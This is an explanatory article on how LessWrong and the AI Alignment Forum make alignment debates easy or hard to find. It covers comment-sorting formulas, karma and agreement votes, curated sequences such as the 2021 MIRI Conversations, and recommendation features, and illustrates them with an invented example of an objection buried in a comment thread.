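# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum try to keep alignment arguments findable

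## How does an argument get buried on a public forum?

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked discussion websites that have hosted much of the debate about AI alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. Researchers and interested outsiders have argued there in articles, comments and long written exchanges, which almost anyone can read. An argument is buried when it is public but an interested reader is unlikely to find it, or to find it together with its replies. For example, an objection from 2019 may sit under an article on a different subject, where someone who encounters the original claim today is unlikely to see it.

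### Two sites on one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. His essays drew in readers who cared about both rationality and AI, and LessWrong's FAQ gives this as the historical reason for the number of AI posts on the site. The Alignment Forum has a narrower focus. Its developers opened a beta on 10 July 2018 and officially launched the site on 29 October, according to a short history on the EA Forum, a sister site that runs on the same software and serves the effective altruism movement.

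Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs a conference campus in Berkeley, operates both sites. An independent board with members from the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions about the Alignment Forum. Donations pay for most of this work. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone warned that it expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million, and promised to find another host for LessWrong's content if that happened.

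In Lightcone's account, anyone who tried to learn the field from public material in 2017 either failed or needed more than 200 hours, because the ideas spread mainly through conversation with a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano. Company blogs published some alignment research but gave the 50 to 100 people in the field no place to discuss it. When the AI Alignment Forum launched, its developers wrote in the FAQ that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that a forum now promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. They repeated the case three years later in the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), listing immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking among the advantages. They also hoped that the Forum would become the "archive and library of the field".

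A journal is slow, but it gives a published reply a title and a place in an index, which makes the reply easier to find than one in a forum thread. Lightcone believes it largely reached its basic goal, since by 2020 a newcomer could get a footing with 20 to 30 hours of reading. It also cites Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote that the Forum had raised the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Lightcone presented this evidence about its own work while raising funds, and the evidence concerns how well newcomers can learn the main ideas, which they could do without ever encountering the best objections.

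The launch of the Alignment Forum made debates less scattered across different places. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka wrote that it would replace MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum "in an effort to centralize the existing discussion". His team imported the old forum's content and redirected its web addresses so that old links would still work. The team also coordinated new sequences, which are sets of posts to be read in order, as an introduction for newcomers.

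LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a codebase, a database and user accounts. Every new post or comment on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong. LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Forum only if a Forum member promotes them, and their authors can then reply to responses there. According to the 2021 FAQ, the Forum has about 50 to 100 members, and only they can post without review. Working professionally on alignment isn't enough to become a member, partly because each member also acts as a kind of curator. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work to a review queue. Reviewers are supposed to decide within three days and give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a submission. LessWrong publishes the submission without waiting for the decision.

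The Forum therefore holds only a selection of what is on LessWrong, and its page for a post may show fewer replies. The selection is deliberate. One commenter under the FAQ described the Forum as a place where researchers can trust that everything they read will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", which means that some good contributions stay out. A good reply can also be missing because nobody moved it to the Forum. Shortly after the launch, a user who wrote through GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, complained that he had to remember to go back to each comment and move it by hand.

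### How much there is to search

In 2021, near its third birthday, the AI Alignment Forum held approximately 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by several hundred researchers, and its About page still gives those figures. *lesswrong 260509*, an unofficial dataset from a May 2026 crawl of LessWrong, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. These cover every subject on the site, so they do not measure the size of the alignment debate, but they do show how much material surrounds it. Lightcone reports that the amount of new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, although much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text and gave the moderators more to sift.

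Comments are spread unevenly across posts. The average post in the crawl has 19.7 comments, but the median post has four, and about a quarter of posts have none. One post has 2,001 comments, and the deepest reply in the dataset is 91 levels down. Most posts have too few comments to bury a reply, so the problem lies in the minority that people argued about, where later readers most need the replies.

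### Posts, comments and votes

A post is a titled article with its own page. Readers comment beneath it and reply to each other's comments, and the software nests each reply under the comment it answers. A comment and all the replies below it are called a comment thread. Each comment has its own web address, so anyone can link to it. The crawl's record of a comment also includes its author, date, score and the comment it answers, but has no field for a title.

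Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. By the site's convention an upvote means "I want to see more of this" and a downvote the opposite. A user's own karma is the sum of the karma on everything that user has written, and it determines how much the user's votes count. On the scale in LessWrong's *vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding the button down, ranges much more widely:

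| Voter's karma | Value of a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point |
| 100 | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 25,000 | 10 points |
| 500,000 | 16 points (the maximum) |

One strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma counts for as much as ordinary upvotes from ten newcomers. The team says it weights votes this way because people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. A commenter on the same page recalled that the system was also meant to keep sudden waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score, and LessWrong displays it beside the ordinary one on crossposted material.

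In 2022 LessWrong added agreement votes, so readers can now vote once on whether a comment is worth seeing and again on whether it is right. When the EA Forum's developers adopted the feature, they explained that only the first vote affects the author's karma. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, an outside account of the shared software, interprets the second vote as a way of moving group-think onto a separate axis. The split helps readers look for objections, because a comment with high karma and low agreement is probably a dissent that readers valued. But LessWrong introduced agreement votes only for comments. Readers who admire a post but think its conclusion is false can't record their disagreement in a separate vote, and the post's karma may stay high long after an objection has persuaded them.

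### Place, time and form

An argument can disappear from view when someone makes it deep in a comment thread about something else, as in this invented example. Ruth publishes a post called "Approval training makes shutdown safe". She argues that if developers train an AI system only to win its overseer's approval for each single step, the system will have no long-term goal and so no reason to resist shutdown. The post earns 150 karma. The first commenter asks about the cost of all that human feedback, Ruth answers, and the commenter asks a follow-up question. In the third reply, Owen raises an objection that, if correct, defeats the post's argument. He argues that overseers approve of steps they expect to turn out well, so training for approval does reward planning ahead.

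Ruth and Owen argue about a post for forty comments. She grants one premise early and another much later, he narrows his claim, and the thread stops before either of them writes that the post's conclusion is wrong. A year later, in a comment on somebody else's post about computing budgets, Ruth mentions in passing that Owen was right about approval training.

Owen's objection is buried by place on the day he writes it. It sits deep in a thread that began with a question about cost, under a post whose title states the opposite conclusion. Ruth's concession is even harder to find, since nobody would look for it under a post on computing budgets. Comments, which have no titles of their own, make up roughly three-fifths of the text on LessWrong. Multiplying the crawl's totals by its average lengths gives about 96 million words of comments and 61 million words of posts. The true share is probably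 higher, because the crawl leaves out Shortform, a format for rough and exploratory thoughts, which users post as comments on a page of their own.

A whole post, along with its comments, gets harder to find as it ages. LessWrong's homepage ranks recent posts by a mixture of age and karma, so a popular post stays near the top for longer, but newer ones eventually push it down. By default the list leaves out "personal blogposts", which are posts that the moderators have not classed as Frontpage material. Only 49.2% of posts in the crawl carry a Frontpage date, and the others may never have appeared on the homepage for an ordinary visitor. A separate feed of recent discussion shows new comments on old posts, but it is ordered purely by date and displays only a few comments for each post, so Ruth's concession would drop out of it as newer comments arrived. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's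 FAQ, suggested that people also have less reason to write a comment after a post's main burst of readers, because fewer people will see it. If that is right, some late objections were never written because nobody thought them worth the effort.

Burial by form can keep readers from finding an argument even when they have the right page open. The refutation of Ruth's post is spread across a series of comments, and the reader has to assemble it. At the crawl's average of 106 words a comment, forty comments come to about 4,200 words, as long as a substantial article but without an abstract, headings or a conclusion. Some of the site's good features probably make this worse. The comment box encourages long messages, because the Enter key starts a new paragraph and no keyboard shortcut submits the comment. The commenting guidelines ask people to explain rather than persuade and to get curious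 when they disagree, which is good advice for two people trying to understand each other but gives neither of them any particular duty to announce the result.

### Finding the argument and finding its reply

Suppose somebody searches for "approval training" and finds Ruth's post. They may end up worse informed than before, because the post is persuasive, has 150 karma and doesn't show that Ruth has given up the argument. A feature can help readers find an argument without helping them find its best reply, or the reverse. A list of highly rated posts would make Ruth's post easier to find, but not Owen's objection. A direct link to Owen's comment would show readers the objection, but perhaps not Ruth's attempts to answer it, and almost certainly not her concession.

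The reply is usually harder to find than the claim, because a reader can search for a claim by its subject but has to know or guess that an objection exists before looking for it. The objector may also use different words. Owen can make his point without writing "shutdown", so a search for that word may miss his reply.

Links between pages can close part of this gap. Beneath a post, GreaterWrong lists the other posts and comments that link to it, so if Ruth's concession linked to her old post, a reader of that post could find the concession. Searching such a list takes some patience, however. The one beneath LessWrong's FAQ has dozens of entries, most of them monthly welcome threads. An argument would attract fewer routine links than a help page, but the list is sorted by karma, so a passing remark with two or three points would still go to the bottom. If Ruth only mentions Owen's name, without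 a link, her concession will not appear in the list at all.

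## How does comment sorting decide which replies are read?

The site chooses the order of the comments below Ruth's post. The order hardly matters when there are four comments, but when there are two hundred, most people start at the top and stop before the end, so it largely determines which replies they see. One reader complained under LessWrong's FAQ that most people look over the top-scoring comments and never scroll far enough to reach a new one.

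LessWrong has offered at least six orderings, two of them only on an earlier version of the site:

| Ordering | What comes first |
|---|---|
| Top | The comment with the highest net score |
| New | The latest comment |
| Old | The earliest comment |
| Popular (earlier site) | High-scoring comments, but with a heavy discount for old votes |
| Best (earlier site) | Comments with a high share of upvotes, after an allowance for small numbers of votes |
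| Magic (present site) | Comments that are both new and upvoted |

Visitors who never open the sorting menu see comments in the default order, which LessWrong has changed several times. In about 2011 the default was "popular", according to a post about the site's settings by matt, who helped run the earlier site. By January 2013 LessWrong had switched new users to "best", a sorting method from Reddit. The earlier LessWrong ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code, which LessWrong's developers found hard to maintain and began to replace in 2017.

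The new software went back to sorting comments by karma by default. According to *LW Update 2018-08-03* (2018), the site uses the first of these settings that it finds: the order the reader has picked on that page, a default attached to the page, or a preference saved in the reader's profile. If it finds none of them, it puts the comments with the highest karma first.

The current default order for comments is less clear. When the reader under the FAQ asked for "magic" as the default, one team member promised to raise it with the others, and someone else, apparently also on the team, answered "oh I thought we already changed this". In 2024 a commenter under *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, an announcement about the homepage, still called "top scoring" the default for comments. The FAQ gives a formula for ranking posts on the homepage, but neither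 it nor the README of the site's code gives one for comments. The code is public, so a programmer could check how comments were sorted by default on any given date.

### Why early comments stay on top

Under "top" sorting, a comment's position depends only on its karma, which takes time to collect. Suppose 1,000 people read Ruth's post, 800 of them in the first two days. Nearly all of them can vote on a comment posted in the first hour, but at most 200 can vote on one posted on the third day. If one reader in twenty gives each comment an ordinary one-point upvote, the early comment ends up with about 50 points and the late one with at most 10, even though readers liked them equally.

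The real gap will probably be wider, because the late comment starts near the bottom of the page, where many of those 200 people never see it, while the early one keeps collecting votes at the top. The documentation for Lemmy, another forum program, describes threads where new comments sink like this as "a race to comment early".

Objections are likely to do badly when comments are sorted by votes, because most voters have left by the time a careful objection is posted. A reader can write a joke or a word of thanks in a minute, but may need a week to find the flaw in a long technical argument and another evening to explain it.

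### The Wilson bound

Reddit's "best" was an attempt to fix this, and the announcement *New “Best” comment sorting system* told LessWrong's users that it should make good late comments much more visible. It ranks comments by the share of their votes that are upvotes, so a late comment can overtake an early one with far fewer votes. The raw share would be a poor guide, however, since a comment with a single upvote has a perfect score. "Best" therefore uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the share of upvotes a comment would get if very many people voted on it:

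bound = ( p + z²/(2n) − z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here n is the number of votes on the comment, p is the share that are upvotes, and z sets how cautious the bound is. For 95% confidence z is 1.96, the value the programmer erose (2021) used in a short implementation of the formula. The bound is well below p when n is small and rises towards p as votes accumulate.

For simplicity, this example counts every vote as one point. An early comment has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, and a late one has 8 upvotes and no downvotes. "Top" puts the early comment first, by 20 points to 8. "Best" puts the late comment first because its bound is higher. The early comment has n = 60 and p = 0.667, so the numerator of the formula is 0.667 + 0.032 − 0.124 = 0.575, and dividing by 1.064 gives a bound of about 0.54. The late comment has n = 8 and p = 1, so its bound is 1 ÷ 1.48, or about 0.68.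 Even with only five upvotes and no downvotes, the late comment would rank first under "Best", with a bound of 0.57.

The formula can give odd results further down the page. One LessWrong user asked whether it was a bug that "best" sometimes placed comments with a score of −5 or lower above comments close to zero. It may not have been, since a comment with 10 upvotes and 15 downvotes has a bound of 0.23, while a comment with a single upvote has a bound of 0.21. The second bound is lower because one vote is weak evidence.

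Late comments also need some votes before the formula can rank them highly. The blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) plotted the score of a comment with 85% upvotes and concluded that it took about 25 votes to reach its true level. At 95% confidence the score rises more slowly than that, with the bound at about 0.66 after 25 votes and only 0.77 after 100. A reply posted after most readers have left may never get that many votes.

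"Best" has a more serious drawback for dissenting replies, because sorting by the share of upvotes favours comments that draw few downvotes. The comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes won the approval of five times as many people as its rival, and its downvotes may simply show that it challenged something many readers believed. If Owen's objection is late, "best" improves its chances of being read, but if it is also unwelcome, "best" may reduce them overall.

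### Should a new comment have to prove itself?

Evan Miller, a programmer and statistics writer, had recommended the Wilson bound for ranking anything that people rate. In *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a LessWrong user objected that his method was complicated and poorly motivated, and that it took no account of how votes usually fall on a particular site. The user proposed to start from an assumption about the typical comment and revise it as votes came in. If k of a comment's n votes are upvotes, its estimated quality is

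(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

This amounts to giving each comment a imaginary upvotes and b imaginary downvotes before anyone has voted. The site would calculate both numbers from its past votes. The ratio a/(a + b) is the average share of upvotes, and the sum a + b is large when comments are much alike in quality and small when they differ a lot. (In statistical terms, a and b are the parameters of a beta distribution.)

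The user's example was a comment with 5 upvotes and no downvotes against one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes. The Wilson bound always gives the same ranking. The alternative gives different rankings on different sites, as some illustrative values of a and b show:

| Method | 5 up, 0 down | 40 up, 10 down |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson bound at 95% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Alternative, comments much alike (a = b = 10) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
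| Alternative, comments very uneven (a = b = 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Five upvotes in a row are good evidence that a comment is excellent if most comments on the site are either excellent or terrible, but they are probably luck if most comments are middling.

Several commenters defended the existing method. One had ranked vendors by customer feedback, using both the Wilson formula and a Bayesian relative of it, and recalled that the results never differed by more than about 10%. But both formulas give cautious lower bounds, so the comparison is little evidence about a method without that caution. The user who had proposed the change admitted he didn't know whether the differences would be large on real data. In *Bayesian Average Ratings*, published in November 2012, Miller (2012) offered his own Bayesian method as a more flexible solution than the Wilson bound.

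For a late objection, what matters is the score a comment starts with before anyone has voted on it. Under the Wilson bound it starts at zero, which the LessWrong user described as "guilty until proven innocent". Under the alternative it starts at the site's average, which places it somewhere in the middle of the page. One commenter wanted to show new comments near the top to learn whether they were any good, since otherwise they "drop into the void". Another pointed out that readers would then have to get past many comments that interest nobody.

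The user also noted that a high share of upvotes doesn't make a comment important, and suggested multiplying the estimate by, for example, the square root of the number of votes. With the plain shares from the earlier example, the comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes scores about 5.2 and the one with 8 upvotes and no downvotes scores about 2.8, so the contested comment ranks first again. This weighting also restores part of the early comment's advantage.

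The reader who wanted a new default on LessWrong proposed dividing a comment's upvotes by the number of people who had a chance to vote. The site would count the page's views since the comment appeared and sort by upvotes per view, with a small correction for comments that few people had seen. A comment with 6 upvotes from 200 views would then rank above one with 40 upvotes from 4,000. However, page views overstate how many people read a comment far down the page. A commenter in the earlier debate had already suggested estimating how far each visitor had scrolled.

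### A temporary lift for new comments

"Magic" is simpler and ranks new comments higher than their scores alone would. The homepage does the same for new posts, as the developers explained in *LW Update 1/5/2018* (2018). LessWrong's FAQ doesn't give the exact weighting of score and age for comments, but Lemmy publishes a formula of the same general kind. It adds 3 to a comment's score, takes the logarithm, and divides the result by (age in hours + 2)^1.8.

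Under Lemmy's formula, a two-hour-old comment with 3 points easily outranks a two-day-old comment with 100 points. A year later, the difference in their ages is proportionally tiny, and the comment with 100 points has a ranking value about two and a half times as high. The same is true of any formula that divides by a power of age in this way. A late objection is therefore placed where people reading that week can see it and judge it. If they don't vote for it, someone who arrives three years later will find it about as far down as sorting by "top" would have put it.

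### Replies stay under their parents

All these orderings sort one level of a thread at a time, starting with the comments that answer the post directly, then the replies to each of those, and so on. matt described "top" as the best comments "sorted at each comment level". A reply has to stay below the comment it answers so that readers can follow the conversation, so it is ranked only against other replies to the same comment.

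Suppose Owen's objection earns 45 karma, more than any other comment on Ruth's page. It sits three replies below the question about cost, which has 4 karma. Ten other top-level comments have more than 4, and some have long threads. A visitor who sorts by "top" must get through all ten threads before reaching Owen's objection. Switching to "best" or "magic" wouldn't help much, because the objection moves up the page only when the question about cost does, and votes for the objection don't count towards the question.

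If Owen had written the same words as a direct reply to the post, they would have appeared first. He could not have known that when he joined an existing conversation, and it was polite to reply to the person he was talking to.

LessWrong can also collapse comments in long discussions. Under a design its developers worked on, posts with more than 50 comments show low-karma comments as single lines but leave open any that have appeared since the reader's last visit. One developer compared the result to a restaurant menu, which lets people see what is available before they choose. The design can help a comment in Owen's position, because a reply with 45 karma is shown in full among one-line comments and is easier to notice. But readers see only the first few words of an objection with 4 karma, and those may be a polite preamble. One user complained that the opening words told him little about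 whether a comment was worth reading. Readers can change the collapse settings in their accounts, but few newcomers are likely to know that they should.

### What the Alignment Forum leaves out

In August 2018 the developers added an option to the Alignment Forum's sorting menu, "magical sorting (include LW comments)", which showed the Forum's comments together with LessWrong comments that no member had promoted. Visitors had to select it, and they still couldn't vote on the LessWrong comments from the Forum.

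An outsider's objection could therefore have 80 karma on LessWrong but be hidden from a Forum reader who had never opened the menu. The Forum may have changed its display since 2018. Opening the LessWrong copy of the post is the surest way to see both sets of replies.

### Votes on an unwelcome objection

Agreement votes were supposed to help comments that people value but think are wrong. Suppose 20 readers upvote Owen's objection and 15 downvote it because they disagree with him. If karma is the only kind of vote and each vote counts for one point, his comment scores 5. If the 15 use a separate agreement vote to disagree and don't cast a karma vote, it scores 20 and moves up the page.

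Agreement votes do not affect the order. The benefit depends entirely on the 15 readers answering the two questions separately, and not everybody does. One commenter under *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* thought that people's natural first vote is an overall verdict that mixes agreement with approval and how much they got out of the comment. Another user expected his two votes to match in the vast majority of cases. If most people vote like that, an unpopular objection is still sorted low, and the second score only shows again that it was unpopular.

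One user asked for a way to search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement. Unlike comment sorting, such a search could find an objection at the bottom of a thread.

### Score order and date order

People have complained about reading debates in score order since at least the days of "popular". In matt's thread, one user argued that chronological order should have been the default all along. He wrote that readers can pick out the best comments in a chronological list by scanning for high scores, but have no similar way to follow a discussion from the beginning when it is sorted by score. New visitors might also assume that the comments were in chronological order and misunderstand how the debate had gone. He quoted an outsider who had found a debate on LessWrong hard to follow because it "isn't laid out chronologically". Comments that begin with something like "most of the discussion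 so far" are especially confusing when they appear first.

matt replied that comments which depend on each other are usually in the same thread, where nesting keeps them together. He also thought that a newcomer was more likely to stay if the first comment on the page was a good one. He had set up the options as comments for people to vote on, and their scores are close:

| Default order for comments | Score |
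|---|---|
| Old | 13 |
| Top | 11 |
| Popular | 4 |
| New | 2 |

Voters clearly didn't like the existing default, but chronological order's two-point lead was too small to justify switching to it, and matt said his opinion hadn't changed enough for him to do so.

His point about nesting holds for a long exchange between two people, where each comment has one reply and there is nothing to rearrange. It fails when several people answer the same comment and refer to each other's answers. In *Wrong sorting of comment replies*, a bug report about comments on a website of the 3D graphics project Blender, a user suggested sorting direct comments by likes and keeping replies in chronological order. Likes would then determine which of the main objections to a post appear first, without making the arguments beneath them harder to follow.

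LessWrong sorts comments oldest first on posts from before about 2009, when comments had no nesting. Any other order would separate questions from their answers. These posts include many of Yudkowsky's early essays, some of them about AI, and a later correction to one of them goes to the bottom. A reader complained about this in 2024 under the *Enriched tab* announcement. He rarely found the oldest comments the most useful, and after a 17-year-old essay he most wanted to read what people had learned since.

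Several replies to him proposed ways to make later comments easier to see while preserving the original discussion. The simplest was to group comments written more than a year after the post, show them first with the newest on top, and leave the original discussion below in its old order. Others were to divide the comments at the longest gap in time between them, or to have a language model pick out those that update the post. A team member replied that something like this might be the right approach.

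The one-year rule would also suit modern posts. If somebody commented on Ruth's post two years later that she had abandoned its argument, the next visitor would read that comment first. But somebody would have to add that comment, because Ruth made her concession under a different post, about computing budgets, and sorting only reorders the comments already on a page.

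## What do curated sequences keep, and what do they leave out?

A sequence, by contrast, links posts on separate pages in a fixed reading order. Any LessWrong member can make one by clicking "Create New Sequence" on the site's Library page and adding posts, including other people's. The sequence then appears on the member's profile and in the Library under Community Sequences. The moderators list the sequences they value most under Curated Sequences. The Library's Core Readings section includes the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky that gave the format its name.

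A sequence also changes what readers see. According to *Recommendation Features on LessWrong*, when a sequence includes posts by other authors, readers who reach those posts through the sequence get Previous and Next links. If logged-in readers stop halfway, the homepage suggests the first post they haven't read. Someone who reaches one of these posts from a search engine may see no sign that it belongs to a series.

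A curated post is a single post that the moderators have picked out. They choose about three a week, put a star beside each title and email the posts to subscribers. The mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them open the email, so one decision can put a post in front of 15,000 people. Curation gives a post a burst of attention, and a sequence gives it a lasting place among related posts. (The annual review, which has also produced books and lists of the best posts, is a separate process.)

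*Why doesn't the EA Forum have curated posts or sequences* argues for both features. Its author, who had been reviewing old posts on career advice, found that a feed sorted by date suits immediate engagement but is poor for building knowledge that people can use years later. The author thought LessWrong had partly avoided this problem. Both features help keep good posts visible, but neither requires anyone to look for the best reply. If the moderators had curated Ruth's post on approval training, thousands of people might have read it before Owen finished writing his objection.

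### The Alignment Forum's opening sequences

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 with three introductory sequences:

| Sequence | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded Agency | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, MIRI | How an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself |
| Iterated Amplification | Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI | How people could train strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones |
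| Value Learning | Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley | Whether AI systems could learn what people value, and whether that would make them safe |

The developers planned to publish about one post a day for six to eight weeks. Habryka hoped the sequences would become "a major part of how new people get involved" in alignment research. He invited newcomers to ask questions in the comments and asked people who already knew the ideas to give feedback as the posts came out.

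The Forum's first members wanted new research somewhat more than introductions. In a survey of people invited to the beta, 34 respondents rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post, on a scale where 3 meant every month or two and 4 meant every week or two. New theoretical work averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning work 4.2, while clearer explanations and summaries of earlier research averaged 3.7. That may be one reason the team arranged for introductions instead of waiting for someone to write them.

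Daily publication also spread the discussion over many comment sections. A reader who doubted a premise in the third post would write the objection there, and a newcomer could click through to the fourth without reading that objection. One user reported that the LessWrong copies of the Embedded Agency posts often weren't in any sequence, so it was hard to get from one to another.

A sequence like Embedded Agency presents its authors' view of a subject. They decide which objections to mention and how to word them. Readers who want to know how well a view stands up to a determined opponent need a sequence that includes the opponent's own writing.

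### A debate in fifteen posts

MIRI published a sequence in late 2021 and early 2022. It had set up channels on Discord, a chat service, where Yudkowsky debated several researchers who were more optimistic than he was. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, they included Richard Ngo, who had since joined OpenAI; Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center; Shah, by then at DeepMind; Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the first conversations.

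*2021 MIRI Conversations*, arranged by Rob Bensinger, has three parts. The first has four posts, mainly between Ngo and Yudkowsky, on how hard alignment is. The second has six, mostly on Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano over whether AI would advance gradually or in a sudden jump. The third has four more conversations and an open question-and-answer thread. The editors fixed typos and moved a few messages for clarity, but otherwise left the logs close to raw. They also added the running summaries that Ngo and Soares had written in shared documents, and other participants' replies to those summaries.

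The logs preserve partial concessions that a position paper would probably leave out. In the first conversation, Ngo suggested that an AI system might become superhuman at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that if a proof of one difficult theorem would somehow save the world, a system built on "relatively shallow patterns" might plausibly find it, but he denied that alignment research was anything like proving that theorem.

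The sequence also keeps one argument and its reply together. On 19 October Yudkowsky criticized "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting advanced AI by comparison with the computation in living things, in a fictional dialogue. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, replied on 23 December that her report gave a soft upper bound on the date rather than a single best guess. The sequence is supposed to be chronological, but Karnofsky's reply comes directly after the dialogue and before a conversation from September, evidently so that readers would see the two together.

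That arrangement doesn't help readers on every site. MIRI's website lists copies of Yudkowsky's dialogue on MIRI's blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, but copies of Karnofsky's reply only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The sequence also leaves out the blogger Scott Alexander's essay in response, although MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) linked to it. It doesn't include Christiano's 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds" either, which Yudkowsky criticises in the third post.

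The logs left out most replies from the comment sections. The final log opens with an exception, an exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo that Bensinger copied from the public comments on an earlier post. They argued about whether Yudkowsky's idea of "consequentialism", roughly the search for plans that achieve an outcome, was precise enough to base predictions on. Both were already main participants, and an outsider with an equally good objection was less likely to get into the logs.

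Outsiders could post in the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*. One commenter linked to "Consequentialism & Corrigibility", a post he had written partly in response to the first conversation, and asked whether anyone thought his approach to building AI systems that accept correction was fundamentally doomed. The sequence doesn't include his post, so someone who reads the sequence in order learns of it only from a comment under the last of the fifteen posts.

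Few readers are likely to get that far. Another commenter in the thread noted that LessWrong put the combined length at 198,846 words, which would take about 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and asked whether anyone planned to summarise it. The person who wrote the short summaries on MIRI's website called them "extremely cursory" and hoped that others would write deeper, partial ones from their own point of view.

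Even the participants found the conversation hard to summarise. Shah drafted a summary for his newsletter and sent it to both sides, saying that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than posts or papers. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have answered someone else differently. Ngo wanted to replace the term "narrow AI". The final log includes the draft and the corrections, so readers can check the summary against what both men said they meant, but it contains no verdict because the two sides never agreed on one.

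### Can the author add the rebuttal later?

The main objection to sequences is that they keep an author's argument but leave out later rebuttals. Suppose Ruth makes a sequence of six posts, and the last four build on the conclusion of the second, "Approval training makes shutdown safe". Owen objects in the comments under the second post, but readers who click the Next link can miss his objection. After Ruth changes her mind, the sequence is more misleading than the second post alone, because four more posts treat her mistake as established.

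But Ruth can still change the sequence. She could remove the second post or add a seventh that explains what Owen got right. Logged-in readers who had finished the original six might see the new post among their homepage suggestions, since it would be the first one they hadn't read. Karnofsky's reply shows that a sequence can include a rebuttal written two months after the claim.

This only works if the sequence's owner wants to include the rebuttal. Ruth would have to return to an old project and advertise her own error, and she may no longer want to do either. Owen would also have to turn his objection from a comment into a post, because a sequence can contain only posts. He could then make a rival sequence that puts Ruth's post first and his answer second. That would help readers who start from his sequence, but those who start from Ruth's would still go on to her third post. Editing therefore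 works well for debates with an active editor, as the MIRI conversations had, but poorly for the many sequences that their authors have probably stopped maintaining.

### What people have read

Many people will read a very long sequence if they hear about it often enough. A LessWrong user ran a community survey at the end of 2023 and received 558 responses. Of those who answered the question about Yudkowsky's original Sequences, 38.2% had read all or nearly all of them, and 2.9% had never heard of them. For the Codex, a collection of Scott Alexander's essays that LessWrong also lists among its Core Readings, the figures were 25.0% and 12.0%.

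The respondents chose to take part, so they were probably keener on the site than the average visitor. Later surveys were smaller than the 2016 one, which had 3,083 responses, and the organiser suspected that the rise in the share who had read the Sequences came partly from reaching a more devoted group. But even if 38.2% is too high for the whole readership, 211 people said they had read nearly all of a very large body of work.

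They didn't have to discover it themselves, however, because LessWrong recommends the Sequences to new users, has shown them to logged-out visitors on its homepage, and points people to e-book and audiobook editions. An argument between two researchers in 2019 gets none of this publicity. The survey included a question about how much of Yudkowsky's writing people had read but none about the replies, so the 38.2% would include someone who had read every essay and none of the comments. One user complained that the Sequences had become "a fixed set of documents" without productive discussion around them.

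### Older posts chosen by algorithm

Moderators and authors can select only posts they know about, and LessWrong has also tried to bring back other posts automatically. An early version of its homepage showed three random posts from the site's history in a section called From the Archives. In April 2024 the team began testing a recommendation system. *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* describes its "Enriched" tab, which took half its posts from the ordinary list of recent posts and half from personalised recommendations.

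At first the system had trouble recommending anything more than a year old. One developer guessed that this was because its data overwhelmingly showed people reading recent posts. The results were also hard to judge. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reported that people vote much less on older posts, which didn't necessarily mean they valued them less. The team relied on click rates and on checking by eye whether the choices seemed good. Readers who used the recommendations did click more often, but a click shows only that a title attracted someone. A title like "Approval training makes shutdown safe" can attract clicks, but Owen's comment has no title to attract them.

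The team made Enriched the default for logged-in users later in 2024, and *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* warned that the available tabs might change. It is unclear whether Enriched is still the default in October 2026. LessWrong has since added a feed, which *LessWrong Feed* presented as a way to keep up with ongoing conversations. In *How do you read Less Wrong*, a user complained that the redesign had removed the list of all new posts and comments, newest first. A late objection appeared at the top of that list at least briefly, whatever its score.

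In a discussion of an earlier recommendation feature, one user wanted LessWrong to keep recommending valuable old posts whose research had failed to replicate, with a note about the failure. A similar note on Ruth's post would let the site recommend it without misleading readers.

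## Can tags and wiki pages lead a reader to an argument?

Tags group posts by subject, whereas a recommendation system predicts which posts a particular user might click on. A tag is a topic label that users attach to posts, and each tag has a page listing its posts. A reader interested in AI boxing, the idea of sealing a dangerous AI system off from the outside world, can open that tag's page and see posts from different years listed together.

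Tags can also lead a reader to posts that don't contain the words they would search for. If Owen had written his objection as a post, anyone who understood it could have tagged it with the right subject.

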